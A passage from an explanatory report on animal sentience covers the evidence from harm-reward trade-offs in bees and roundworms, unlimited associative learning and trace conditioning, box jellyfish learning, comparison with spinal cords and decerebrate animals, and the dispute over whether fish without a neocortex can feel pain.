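A bee can't tell how strong an unscented sugar solution is without tasting it. The average number of times a bee landed on a feeder and left without feeding fell from 2.45 on its first foraging trip to 1.09 on its last, which suggests that the bees had learned to choose feeders by colour or position. In a follow-up with only ten bees, they landed in the same pattern even though the feeders were empty during the test. This helps to rule out the possibility that sugar merely dulls a bee's response to heat once it has landed. Gibbons and colleagues describe the trade-off as consistent with pain but not as formal proof of it.

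### How a worm's neurons produce a trade-off

The roundworm *C. elegans* seems to behave quite similarly. Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, put worms inside a ring of concentrated fructose, which can kill them by drying them out. With a moderately concentrated ring and no food odour outside it, about 30% of fed worms left within 15 minutes. Two drops of odour raised this to 80%, and weaker odour had a smaller effect. When the ring was 50% more concentrated, nearly all the fed worms stayed inside, even with the odour present. But about half of the worms that had gone an hour without food crossed it, and still more crossed after five hours without food.

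So the worms, like Cabanac's rats, put up with more harm for a bigger reward. The complete map of the worm's nervous system helped Ghosh and colleagues to work out how this happens:

1. A pair of sensory neurons called AWA responds to the food odour, and a pair called ASH responds to the fructose.
2. Both signals reach a pair of neurons called RIM through other neurons in between. The odour signal quiets RIM and the fructose signal excites it.
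3. When RIM is active, the worm tends to back up and turn around. When RIM is quiet, the worm tends to keep going forward.
4. RIM also releases a chemical called tyramine, which spreads to ASH and makes it more sensitive to fructose. ASH then excites RIM more strongly, and RIM releases more tyramine.
5. Hunger quiets RIM. This weakens the feedback loop, so the same fructose produces a weaker signal.

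The researchers tested the loop by interfering with it at several points. Mutant worms that lacked tyramine, or the receptor through which it acts on ASH, readily crossed the stronger ring even when well fed. An hour without food didn't make the worms without the receptor any more likely to cross. When the researchers added tyramine to the dish, hungry worms crossed as rarely as fed ones. When they silenced RIM in fed worms, about half crossed, and an hour without food made no difference. The loop therefore seems to account for the whole effect of an hour without food, though other mechanisms contribute after five hours.

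A simple sum gives the general idea. Suppose that a worm approaches the food when

hunger × odour > harm

Suppose a worm crosses when its hunger multiplied by the strength of the odour is greater than the strength of the harm. Let the odour have a strength of 4 and the harm a strength of 3. A worm with a hunger of 0.5 stays where it is, because the product is 2, while a worm with a hunger of 1 crosses, because the product is 4. A stronger odour could also make the first worm cross, since an odour of 7 would give a product of 3.5.

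In the real circuit, hunger mainly turns down the harm signal rather than turning up the odour. Dividing both sides by hunger gives a version that is closer to this:

odour > harm ÷ hunger

The barrier now counts as 6 for the first worm and 3 for the second, while the odour counts as 4 for both. The worm's nervous system is more complicated than either formula. Its choices are partly random, and in Ghosh and colleagues' simulation, the tyramine signal had to build up over minutes and start only once RIM's activity passed a threshold.

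Even so, the worm needs only a few signals that strengthen or weaken one another to make this trade-off. A one-line computer program can do the same calculation. A slime mould, which has no neurons, can also trade off food against exposure to light.

### Does the worm discredit trade-offs?

Irvine's doubts about the criterion start from the view that the worm probably isn't sentient. In *What if worms were sentient?*, Oressia Zalucki and two colleagues assumed instead that it was, and looked for the neurons behind another of its trade-offs, between food and the repellent smell of octanol. According to Weir, they needed only five neurons to explain it: two that detect the food and the octanol, two that adjust the response, and one that passes on a command to the motor neurons. Similar circuits in mammals control the stretch reflex in the spinal cord and carry out unconscious processing in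 the retina.

The comparison with the spinal cord is a stronger argument than the small number of neurons, because it doesn't depend on knowing how many neurons it takes to feel something. It cannot show that the worm feels nothing, because a simple circuit might have a different role in a worm than in a spinal cord, and the worm has nearly 300 other neurons. But if this kind of circuit can operate without feeling in a mammal, a worm's trade-off gives little reason to think it feels anything.

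Brown and Birch, who defend the criterion, point out that nobody can be sure that worms aren't sentient, so a worm's passing a test isn't enough to discredit it. They consider the worm's trade-offs poor evidence because of the mechanism that produces them. The worm heads towards a smell that usually accompanies food, and there is no sign that it represents the food itself, or its own condition, separately from the signals it is currently receiving. A bee in the feeder experiment, by contrast, had to learn that an arbitrary colour stood for sugar or heat at a particular place.

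### Seven ways to make the same choice

Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, but they don't claim the list is complete. The table below applies each one to a bee choosing between a hot feeder with strong sugar and a cool feeder with weak sugar.

| Mechanism | How the bee would choose | Is feeling involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers how the heat and the sugar feel, along with anything else it knows, and makes a decision. | Yes |
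| Automatic affective competition | It feels, imagines or remembers both the heat and the sweetness, and the stronger feeling determines what it does. | Yes |
| Attention capture | The two signals compete before the bee is aware of either. Only the winner becomes a feeling, which drives the choice. | Yes |
| Affectively learned habit | Past pain and pleasure have trained it to go to one colour. It may feel nothing when it chooses. | Yes, during learning |
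| Unconscious capture | One unfelt signal suppresses the other, as hunger suppresses the worm's response to fructose. | No |
| Unconsciously learned habit | An unfelt reward signal has trained it to go to one colour. | No |
| Fixed decision rule | It follows an inherited rule that tends to balance costs and benefits well. | No |

Some parasitic wasps seem to use a fixed rule to decide when to stop laying eggs in one group of caterpillars and look for another. Under this rule, the probability that a wasp leaves in a given period depends on how many caterpillars it has met there. Natural selection has shaped the rule to balance the gains and losses of leaving, so the wasp needn't represent either.

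An inherited rule of this kind can't explain the bees' choices, because the colour that meant heat was pink for some bees and yellow for others. It is much harder to tell whether a bee's learned habit came from pain or from an unfelt error signal, because either could lead it to land on the same feeders.

Brown and Birch suggest some experiments that might help. If current pain grips a bee's attention more than remembered pain does, the bee should need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to land on it. Suppose that bees readily landed on a hot feeder for 40% sugar when the alternative was 20%, but kept leaving before they had finished. The heat would then count for more while they were on the feeder than when they remembered it, which a single fixed rule for weighing heat against sugar would not predict. Researchers could also test whether a harmful stimulus disrupts an animal's performance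 on a demanding task.

Neither result would be decisive. People don't always treat current pain as worse than future pain, and sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later. A signal that isn't felt could also fade in memory.

### What makes a trade-off better evidence

On Brown and Birch's account, a trade-off is better evidence of sentience when it has more of the following features:

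- The animal connects the good and bad values to a representation of things in the world.
- It combines information from different senses or different times.
- The trade-off interacts with attention and memory.
- A fast, centralised way of deciding takes over from slower or less centralised ones as the stimulus becomes more intense.

They judge that the trade-offs found in rats, iguanas, fishes, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and that the worm's trade-offs have none.

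The claim that the worm has none of these features seems too strong. Ghosh and colleagues call the worm's choice "multisensory" because it combines a smell with a harmful concentration of fructose. They also propose that the slow build-up of tyramine acts as a memory of recent danger, and they compare the feedback from RIM to the way human brains direct attention. These are very modest versions of what Brown and Birch have in mind, but if modest versions don't count, Brown and Birch need to specify how much integration or memory is enough. The first feature separates the worm from the bee most clearly, though even here they allow that worms may be capable of a kind of spatial learning.

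It is also uncertain whether these features accompany feeling. Brown and Birch acknowledge that a lot of unconscious processing in the human brain, such as the control of posture, combines information. They know of no test of whether people can make trade-offs just as well without being conscious of what they are weighing. Such an experiment would be hard to design because researchers disagree about whether unconscious affective states exist. The finding that thirsty people drank more after being shown happy faces they didn't notice is at least a hint that part of a trade-off can be unfelt.

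The trade-offs that bees and crabs make count against the crude view that these animals are "reflex machines" whose behaviour never changes with circumstances. A sceptic now has to concede that bees evaluate their options centrally, and argue that they do so without feeling anything. This still leaves open how probable sentience is.

### When pain gets in the way

Cabanac's theory implies that pain helps an animal to choose well. Brown, in an earlier commentary, doubted this even for humans, because pain may capture attention and make it harder to consider anything else. Someone who has just stubbed a toe on the way to an appointment doesn't calmly weigh the pain against being late. A patient deciding whether to have an operation would probably think more clearly about a painless problem found on a scan than about one that hurt.

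Experiments support this. Pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and at noticing when a letter on a screen matches the one shown two letters earlier. People in pain also take more risks and care more about immediate rewards.

Brown and Birch reply that pain might interfere with careful reasoning and still be essential to an older way of deciding, in which feelings directly drive an animal's behavior. As a tunnel gets colder, for example, discomfort could increasingly pull a rat's attention away from the drink. The amount it drank would still fall smoothly, even though the rat never compared the cold with the drink. Invertebrates may have only this older way of deciding.

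This is plausible, but it makes trade-offs harder to use as a test. If a smooth trade-off is evidence of pain because it shows harm being weighed against reward, and an abrupt one is evidence because it shows that the harm took over, almost any response to harm will count. The rats that suddenly stopped eating in the old shock experiments would then look as sentient as Cabanac's. Before an experiment, researchers would need to specify which pattern they expect from pain, and at what intensity, as well as which pattern they expect without pain.

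### Does explaining a trade-off explain it away?

In a commentary on Birch's work, Björn Brembs, a neurogeneticist at the University of Regensburg, warns that any criterion based on a type of behaviour could be "defined away" as neurobiologists work out the mechanism, even though the behaviour itself has not changed. He argues that once biologists know the worm's circuit, its choice between hunger and the risk of drying out "reduces to a single inhibitory synapse". His second example is courtship in fruit flies. As courtship goes on, rising dopamine activity increasingly suppresses the neurons that detect threats. A male that carries on despite danger does so because the danger now counts for less in his brain, not because he has weighed it against the chance to mate. Brembs expects neurobiologists to find more cases like this.

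The worm's circuit is more complex than a single synapse, at least as Ghosh and colleagues describe it. RIM has no synapse onto ASH, so the tyramine has to spread between them. But the warning doesn't depend on that detail. Any behaviour that a nervous system produces has some explanation in terms of neurons, so it matters whether such an explanation is enough to undermine the evidence for feeling.

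Weir reports that people in Cabanac's experiments endured cold or muscle pain for longer when they stood to earn more money. If neuroscientists traced every synapse involved in one person's decision to stay in the cold, they would find neurons exciting and inhibiting one another, and perhaps a signal from the expected payment that damped the response to cold. They might never find a separate event that they could call weighing. But the cold still hurt that person, so a complete explanation of the circuit behind a choice does not show that the choice involved no feeling.

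Finding the circuit behind a trade-off doesn't rule out pain in people, and it shouldn't be enough to rule it out in a worm. But we have other evidence that people feel pain, such as their reports and our own experience, so we would be just as sure of it if trade-offs turned out to be worthless as evidence. For a worm, trade-offs are one of only a few pieces of evidence, so losing them would matter much more.

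In the earlier example, a marker found in 60% of sentient species and 20% of non-sentient ones raised the probability of sentience from 10% to 25%. Suppose that, after seeing how few neurons a simple trade-off needs, someone decides that 50% of non-sentient species probably make such trade-offs too. The same marker would then raise the probability from 10% to only about 12%, so the worm's behaviour would be much weaker evidence of sentience even though it hasn't changed.

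Brembs's phrase "defined away" also describes the temptation, when an unwelcome animal passes a test, to add a requirement that it fails. Brown and Birch could reply that doctors were also right to revise the signs of hepatitis. But doctors eventually found viruses that confirmed their revisions, and nothing comparable yet confirms that representing the world makes a trade-off more likely to be felt. Until something does, the refined criterion may mainly reflect which animals people already suspected of being sentient.

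If someone traced the bees' circuit and found that a memory of sugar simply suppresses a memory of heat, the bees' trade-offs would, like the worm's, become weaker evidence of sentience. But the bees would still have had to learn what each colour meant, and it would remain unclear whether they could have learned it without feeling the heat.

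## Learning as evidence, and what unconscious systems can learn

Some researchers think that certain kinds of learning require conscious experience. If they are right, the way the bees learned which feeders were hot could be evidence of consciousness, whether or not their later choices are.

### Four kinds of learning

The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which an organism stops responding to a repeated, harmless stimulus. Mason and Lavery (2022) give the example of the mimosa in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the dispute over pain in fish. The plant's leaves close when touched, but stop closing after repeated drops of water. They still close at the touch of a finger, so the plant hasn't simply run out of energy. Slime moulds habituate too, so habituation is a poor sign of feeling.

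In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another that matters to it, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Macri, Baciadonna and Giurfa let honeybees smell an odour and gave them sugar just before the odour ended. The bees learned to respond to the odour in anticipation of the sugar. Psychologists call this delay conditioning when the two stimuli overlap, as they did here.

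In trace conditioning, the first stimulus ends before the second begins, so the animal has to retain some trace of it. When the experimenters left a gap between the odour and the sugar, the bees still learned, though not as well. But they failed to learn when the experimenters stroked them with a feather or flashed a light during the gap. The same distractions had no effect on delay conditioning. Macri and colleagues infer that bees need attention to bridge the gap, which seems right. They also suggest that this attention is conscious, which is much less certain, because there is some evidence that people with blindsight can attend to things they report not seeing.

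Reversal learning requires an animal to learn a rule and then its opposite. An experimenter might teach a bee that blue means sugar and green means water, then swap the two and see how long the bee takes to switch. Honeybees can learn such reversals with odours. The speed of the switch matters because an animal could also switch slowly, as the old habit wears off and a new one forms.

### Unlimited associative learning

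Ginsburg and Jablonka, the biologists who speculated about experience in early nerve nets, don't treat any one of these abilities as sufficient evidence of consciousness. They propose a package called unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) describe its five components in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*:

- The animal can learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes.
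- The combination can be new to the animal, with no built-in meaning.
- The animal can build chains of associations. Once it knows that a light predicts food, it can learn that a tone predicts the light (second-order conditioning).
- It can learn across a gap in time (trace conditioning).
- It quickly changes its behaviour when something good becomes worthless or dangerous.

The learning is "unlimited" in the sense that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations open to it.

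The argument for linking this package to consciousness is based on an analogy with research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree that certain capacities, such as metabolism and reproduction, are together sufficient for it. Heredity as open-ended as that of DNA arguably couldn't have arisen without all of these capacities, so the transition to life must have been complete by the time such heredity evolved.

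Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka make a similar list of eight features for consciousness: broadcasting information widely within the brain, binding features into objects, selective attention, representing the world and one's body, integrating information over time, evaluating things as good or bad, acting through a body, and distinguishing oneself from everything else. They expect most researchers to agree that a living thing with all eight would be conscious, and they argue that unlimited associative learning needs all eight. An animal can't learn about a buzzing black-and-yellow object, for example, without binding those features together and picking the object out from its background. On their argument, an animal that learns in this way must have passed the transition to consciousness.

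Birch and colleagues argue that unlimited associative learning requires the eight features, but for nearly every feature they claim only that it requires "some basic form". This is the weak point, because researchers might agree that the eight features are enough for consciousness in the forms that people have, but not in their most basic forms. Gottlieb (2024) reaches a related conclusion in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, arguing that this kind of learning clearly counts as evidence on only a handful of theories. Birch and colleagues accept that their proposal is incompatible with higher-order theories, for instance, which hold that a state becomes conscious only when the brain also represents that state.

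*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) objects that nobody has shown that such learning needs sentience. In one of its examples, octopuses learned from electric shocks not to attack a red ball, but still approached white ones. Researchers found that the circuitry behind this learning fitted "a simple feed-forward model", in which signals pass in one direction.

The proposal also applies only to evolved organisms. Birch and colleagues accept that engineers might build a machine that learns in this open-ended way without the eight features. They compare such a machine to a virus, which has open-ended heredity only because living hosts exist.

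### Which animals have it

Ginsburg and Jablonka judge from the evidence that unlimited associative learning is probably present in most vertebrates, in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and in some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. They tentatively exclude sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms. They treat this kind of learning as a sign of consciousness, but they don't conclude that animals without it lack consciousness.

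When Birch and colleagues wrote, they knew of no animal that had passed a test of all the components together. Even in rats, researchers had studied them separately. Bees had learned about new combinations of visual features but had shown second-order conditioning with smells, so they might have two limited mechanisms instead of one general one. Trace-conditioning experiments also require a gap between the odour and the sugar, and it is hard to be sure that the odour has gone before the sugar arrives.

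The boundary is also less clear than the list suggests. Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) report in *Trace conditioning* that the roundworm *C. elegans* can link stimuli that are seconds apart. The pond snail *Lymnaea* can learn to avoid a taste when the unpleasant consequence comes minutes or even hours later, and other researchers have found second-order conditioning in it. Like sea slugs, *Lymnaea* is a gastropod, so at least one member of an excluded group has two of the five components.

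### Does trace conditioning need awareness?

Birch and colleagues predict that someone who isn't aware of a stimulus will be unable to learn about it in any of the ways that make up the package. Researchers can test this in people, who can say what they noticed. Most of the relevant evidence concerns trace conditioning.

In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played tones to people watching a film and blew puffs of air at their eyes. When a gap of up to a second separated the tone from the puff (trace conditioning), only people who had noticed the connection learned to blink in anticipation. When the two overlapped (delay conditioning), people who hadn't noticed it learned as well. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), Clark and Squire gave some people a demanding task to keep them from noticing the pattern, and explained it to others beforehand. According to Birch's summary of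 this work, distracted people who remained unaware could still do delay conditioning but not trace conditioning.

Only half of this result has held up well. Birch reports that two later studies confirmed that unaware people fail to learn across the gap, but one of them also found that awareness helped with delay conditioning. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* used Clark and Squire's procedure in two experiments and found that people needed awareness for both kinds of conditioning. Some psychologists think all associative learning in humans requires awareness.

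If delay conditioning always involves awareness in people, conditioning would be less useful as a marker of awareness in other systems. Even rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain can learn to associate a cue with a shock, so either those spinal cords are aware or the rule doesn't extend beyond people with intact brains.

Other experiments suggest that people can do trace conditioning without awareness. Researchers have reported it in sleeping people, and *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* cites further reports of it under anaesthesia and in patients with severe disorders of consciousness, including some diagnosed as vegetative. But learning was a good indicator of recovery in those patients, so some of them may have had awareness that their doctors missed.

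Experiments with images that people don't consciously see have also had mixed results. In *Rapid Amygdala Responses during Trace Fear Conditioning without Awareness* (2014), researchers paired some masked faces, but not others, with electric shocks. Participants' expectations of a shock gave no sign that they had noticed the pattern. On the first trial of a later session, neither their expectations nor their skin responses differed between the faces that had come with shocks and those that hadn't. The researchers suspected that the order of the faces had obscured any difference in the skin responses.

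Some of the disagreement may come from using one name for two abilities. Rivi and colleagues distinguish partial trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that sugar will follow a signal, from full trace conditioning, in which it also learns when. Birch links awareness to learning this timing. Mason and Lavery reject trace conditioning in general as a sign of awareness, but agree that full trace conditioning may still need it. Experimenters who want to use trace conditioning as evidence in bees should therefore check that the bees expect the sugar at the right moment.

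In a similar experiment on rapid reversal learning, Travers and colleagues showed people arrowheads pointing left or right, followed by a target on one side of the screen. People who consciously saw the arrowheads learned how their direction related to the target's position, and when the experimenters reversed the relationship, they adapted within a block of 100 trials. People shown masked arrowheads, which they did not consciously see, did not adapt in that time. This gives some support to rapid reversal as a marker, but it is only one study, and the unaware group might have adapted given thousands of trials.

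### A jellyfish that learns from collisions

The Caribbean box jellyfish is about the size of a fingernail and hunts tiny crustaceans among mangrove roots. It has no central brain, but its nervous system includes four small structures called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. The jellyfish judges how far away a root is by how dark it looks against the water. But rain, algae and waves change how clear the water is, so a root that looks faint may be far away or dangerously close.

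Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* describes how Jan Bielecki and his colleagues tested whether the jellyfish could adjust their behaviour. They put 12 in a round tank with pale grey and white stripes on the wall. At first the animals seemed to treat the grey stripes as distant roots and swam into the wall. Over about seven minutes, their average distance from the wall grew from 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres, and their collisions fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute. The neurogeneticist Brembs wants to see the experiment repeated with more animals because the group was small and its performance varied a lot.

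The result is surprising, if it holds. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a review that predates the experiment, found only one report of associative learning in jellyfish and their relatives. That report was about a sea anemone, and later work didn't replicate it. The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) quotes Anders Garm, one of the team's leaders, as saying the jellyfish learn about as quickly as fruit flies and mice.

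The result also complicates the eight criteria for pain. Collisions can damage a box jellyfish's soft body, so learning to avoid them arguably meets the learning criterion as Birch's team worded it in 2021. The team had taken it as a good sign that jellyfish did not convincingly meet any of the criteria.

Bielecki's team also cut rhopalia off the jellyfish and put them in front of a screen. When pale bars appeared, an electrode delivered a weak pulse that imitated a collision. The severed rhopalia began to respond to bars they had previously ignored, sending the signals that normally make a jellyfish swim away. If learning from collisions were enough to show feeling, we would have to conclude that severed rhopalia can feel too.

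### Testing the criteria on spinal cords and sleeping people

Any proposed sign of feeling should be checked against systems that presumably feel nothing. If they show it too, it is weak evidence at best. Mason and Lavery looked for such cases in plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a forebrain ("decerebrate" animals), and people who are unaware of a stimulus. The last group includes people who are asleep or anaesthetised, have blindsight, or are looking at masked images.

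A rat's spinal cord, disconnected from the brain, can learn to keep a hind leg raised to avoid shocks to the foot, and then learns faster with the other leg. Decerebrate rats cry out when something hurts them, turn to the injury and lick or bite it. Cats without a midbrain or forebrain learned that one tone predicted a shock and another didn't, and when the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats slowly learned the reversal.

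| Proposed sign of pain or awareness | Comparison systems that show it |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing from harm | Spinal cords, decerebrate rats, single-celled organisms |
| Tending an injury | Decerebrate rats |
| Responding less after a painkiller | Spinal cords and decerebrate rats (morphine), mimosa plants (a local anaesthetic) |
| Delay conditioning | Spinal cords, decerebrate cats, sleeping people |
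| Trace conditioning | Decerebrate guinea pigs, sleeping people |
| Adjusting an innate response to avoid shocks | Spinal cords, decerebrate rats |
| Learning an arbitrary new action | No convincing case |
| Using information after a delay | People with blindsight fail |

Mason and Lavery conclude that everything down to the sixth row is a "red herring" in the debate over pain. They extend this to animals that learn to approach a place where they have had a painkiller, because classical conditioning could explain it. This extension is less well supported, because they cite no spinal cord or decerebrate animal that seeks out pain relief. Their closest case is an experiment in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine too small for them to feel. It weakens the use of valuing painkillers as a criterion for pain, but it doesn't show that an unconscious system could learn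 to seek relief from an injury.

The results also weaken Crump and colleagues' argument for counting criteria, which is that a non-sentient animal is unlikely to meet all of them. Decerebrate rats tend injuries, respond less to harm after morphine and learn to suppress an innate movement that brings a shock. If these rats feel nothing, several of the behaviours on the list can occur together without feeling.

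### What survives the test

Mason and Lavery think four kinds of evidence are more promising. One is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. People with blindsight open their fingers to the right width when they reach for an object they can't consciously see, but they can't do this after a two-second delay.

Another possible sign of sentience is learning an action outside the animal's natural repertoire, as when a goldfish learns to bump a lever for food. Mason and Lavery call this operant learning, and use "instrumental" for adjustments to innate responses, such as raising a leg. *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary on the jellyfish experiment, describes the jellyfish's learning as operant conditioning. By Mason and Lavery's stricter definition, it is probably instrumental, because box jellyfish already swim away from obstacles. Decerebrate rats failed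 to learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water. Rats that had lost the cortex but kept deeper parts of the forebrain succeeded.

The third kind of evidence comes closest to asking an animal how it feels. Experimenters trained rats to press one lever after receiving a drug that causes anxiety and another lever without it. When the rats encountered a cat, they pressed the first lever, as if the two states felt alike. Unaware people and decerebrate pigeons can also use a signal to choose a response, but not very accurately. Mason and Lavery therefore suggest requiring more than 90% correct choices, penalising wrong guesses, and letting the animal decline to answer.

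The last kind involves self-recognition and memory for particular events. Cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, have passed a mirror self-recognition test. Mason and Lavery regard this as strong evidence that the fish consciously see and sense their own movements, but not that they can feel pain. They propose a version in which a mark on the fish's body is first paired with discomfort, to see whether the fish reacts when it later finds the same mark on itself.

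Some of these abilities may still count as possible evidence of sentience only because nobody has properly tested for them in unconscious systems. It is hard to teach a new action to a decerebrate animal that rarely acts spontaneously, and Mason and Lavery found no attempts to teach one to a spinal cord. In some experiments, people learned when to press a button from images they couldn't consciously see, but they already knew that the task was to press it. Other researchers have also failed to replicate such results.

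### What if the comparison systems do feel something?

All of this assumes that the comparison systems are unconscious, which nobody can prove. Birch does not rule out consciousness even in a disconnected spinal cord. A person with a severed spinal cord may report no feeling below the injury, but the cord below the injury couldn't report a feeling if it had one.

The doubt is most serious for decerebrate animals, because some researchers think that the midbrain is enough for feeling, and many of these animals keep at least part of it. If they are right, Mason and Lavery's case against wound-tending as evidence of sentience loses most of its support, since it depends on decerebrate rats. Their case against slow reversal learning is safer, because it relies on cats that had no midbrain either. The case against painkiller effects and simple avoidance learning is safer still, because spinal cords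 show both.

Evidence from people thought to be unaware has a different problem, because they may have been faintly aware of a stimulus, or have experienced and forgotten it. Mason and Lavery also acknowledge that a briefly unconscious person still belongs to a conscious species. A sleeping brain might learn across a gap only because it has abilities that evolved along with consciousness, in which case an animal that was never conscious might not be able to.

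Still, moderate doubt that spinal cords feel nothing restores little of a marker's value. In the earlier example, a marker raised the probability of sentience from 10% to 25% if 20% of non-sentient species had it, but only to about 12% if 50% did. Suppose the right figure is 50% if spinal cords feel nothing and 20% if they feel something. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that they feel something would use an average of 40% and get about 14%.

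If a few centimetres of rat spinal cord might well feel a shock, then feeling must require much less than most people suppose, and a starting probability of 10% that a roundworm can feel would be too low.

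## Whether feeling needs a particular kind of brain

Most scientists think that a severed spinal cord feels nothing, even if it can learn to avoid a shock, because it has no brain attached. Some researchers are trying to identify which part of a brain matters, and they have mostly argued about fish and insects. The debate about fish is whether pain requires a cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. For insects, researchers disagree about whether a much older arrangement, which vertebrates have in the midbrain, would be enough for feeling.

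### The argument from the missing cortex

The zoologist James Rose argued in 2002 that fish cannot feel pain because they have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. The neuroscientist Brian Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, gave the argument a more general basis. It has four steps:

1. The structure of a piece of neural tissue determines what it can do.
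2. Vertebrates therefore tend to use the same structures for the same basic functions. Smell depends on clusters called glomeruli in the olfactory bulbs, turning towards something seen depends on the layered optic tectum in the midbrain, and locomotion depends on pattern generators in the spinal cord.
3. In people, the cortex is both necessary and sufficient for feeling pain.
4. Fish lack much of the relevant anatomy, so it is reasonable to infer that they don't feel pain.

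Rose (2016), in *Pain in fish*, agrees that fish brains cannot produce pain. He regards the suggestion that they might produce it in some other way as hypothetical.

The third step is weaker than it looks. Haikonen (2016) notes that the cortical areas Key relies on, including the prefrontal, anterior cingulate and insular cortex, are also active at other times. Key also cites reports that link pain to fast electrical rhythms in the cortex, but a rhythm that accompanies pain need not produce it. Evidence from brain damage is more informative. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, cite research in which feelings persisted after damage to the insula on both sides of the brain. They conclude that cortical damage can profoundly change what a person experiences, but that the capacity for experience does not seem to depend reliably on any part of the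 cortex.

Birds are another difficulty, because they also lack a six-layered neocortex, yet Key doesn't deny that they feel pain. In his reply to critics, he complained that some had turned his argument into the claim that no animal without a human cortex can feel pain or behave in complex ways. The complaint is fair, but he then has to identify a feature of neural circuitry that people and birds have but fish lack, and give a reason to think that pain depends on it.

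### Acid in a trout's lip

Much of the dispute goes back to experiments on rainbow trout that Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle published in 2003. They recorded from the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face, while they pressed and heated the skin of anaesthetised fish and applied acid to it. They found 58 receptors, 22 of which were nociceptors. Of those 22, 18 responded to harmful chemicals as well as to pressure and heat.

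The team then injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of some trout. Others received harmless saline or were only handled. A resting trout beats its gill covers about 50 times a minute. The rate rose to about 70 in the saline and handled fish, and to about 90 in the fish given acid or venom. The saline and handled fish started feeding again after about 80 minutes, and the others after nearly three hours. Some of the trout given acid or venom rocked from side to side, and those given acid also rubbed their lips against the gravel.

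Sneddon later found that morphine reduced these effects. In another experiment, the researchers put a tower of Lego bricks in the tank. Trout usually avoid unfamiliar objects, but those injected with acid were less wary of the tower, and morphine restored their caution. This result is more interesting than the rubbing because, as Mason and Lavery point out, rats without a forebrain also tend their injuries. The acid seems to have taken up attention that the fish would otherwise have given to a possible threat.

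Sceptics were more struck by how mild the reaction was. For a fish that size, the injection was like injecting a lemon's volume of acid into a person's lip, yet the trout were eating again within three hours. C-fibres, the slow nerve fibres linked to lingering pain in people, also make up only about 4% of the fibres in the trout's trigeminal nerve, compared with half or more in many mammalian nerves. But the trout's behaviour changed for hours, so the lasting effect didn't need many C-fibres.

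When Newby and Stevens ran the acid experiment on trout in 2008, they saw no rocking or rubbing. Sneddon attributed this to differences in method, including a stronger acid and a tank with no gravel to rub against. That may be right, but it would mean the most pain-like behaviours appear only under some conditions.

Rose and Key could accept all of Sneddon's results and still deny that trout feel pain. In their view, a fish can detect an injury, stop eating and avoid an unfamiliar Lego tower less than usual without feeling anything.

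### Doing the same job with different parts

The usual reply is that a different structure could do the cortex's job. The fish biologist Culum Brown (2016) argues that Key's logic leads to the absurd conclusion that fish can't learn. He adds that five other commentators had accused Key of leaving no room for convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Squid and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes independently.

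This reply shows that Key's second step is at best a rule with exceptions. A crab has no visual cortex, but nobody thinks it is blind, and we can check that it sees by watching it walk around a rock. However, people with blindsight also walk around obstacles, using what remains of their visual system, and say that they see nothing. The examples of convergence, such as seeing, learning and protecting a wound, are abilities that we can observe from outside, unlike feeling. A sceptic can therefore agree that many different structures support these abilities and still doubt that they all support feeling.

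The sceptic's position is also unproven, because nobody has established that pain, unlike vision and learning, can come from only one kind of tissue. Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, finds it puzzling that Key and his opponents draw opposite conclusions from essentially the same anatomy, and suspects that some of them had strong beliefs before they started. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who thinks the midbrain can support experience, accused Key of "repeated failures of scholarship" in defending the view that consciousness belongs only to the cortex.

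### The fish dispute since 2024

In 2024 Ben Diggles and colleagues, including Rose and Key, published *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates*, a review that gives ten reasons and is addressed partly to legislators. Diggles and colleagues say they support animal welfare but want welfare rules to rest on validated measures, and they warn that laws based on weak evidence of pain could have harmful side effects.

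The same year, a group that included Andrews and Birch launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which says there is a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. Birch counted 536 scientists and philosophers among its signatories by January 2025. He notes that some of today's sceptics about fish depend financially on the fish-farming industry but that others have nothing to gain, and he calls himself a reasonable sceptic.

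The two documents disagree less than their titles suggest. Someone who gave trout a 40% chance of feeling pain could accept both that the possibility is realistic and that nobody has demonstrated it. The documents differ mainly on how much evidence a law should require.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a trout left to suffocate in air at slaughter goes through about ten minutes of moderate to intense pain. This estimate could matter a great deal to how people kill fish, but it is not evidence against Rose and Key because it assumes that trout feel pain.

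### A model of the body in its surroundings

If the cortex isn't necessary, something else must separate a brain that feels from a spinal cord. Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein think Merker has identified it. Their argument is about subjective experience in the most basic sense, which this report calls phenomenal consciousness.

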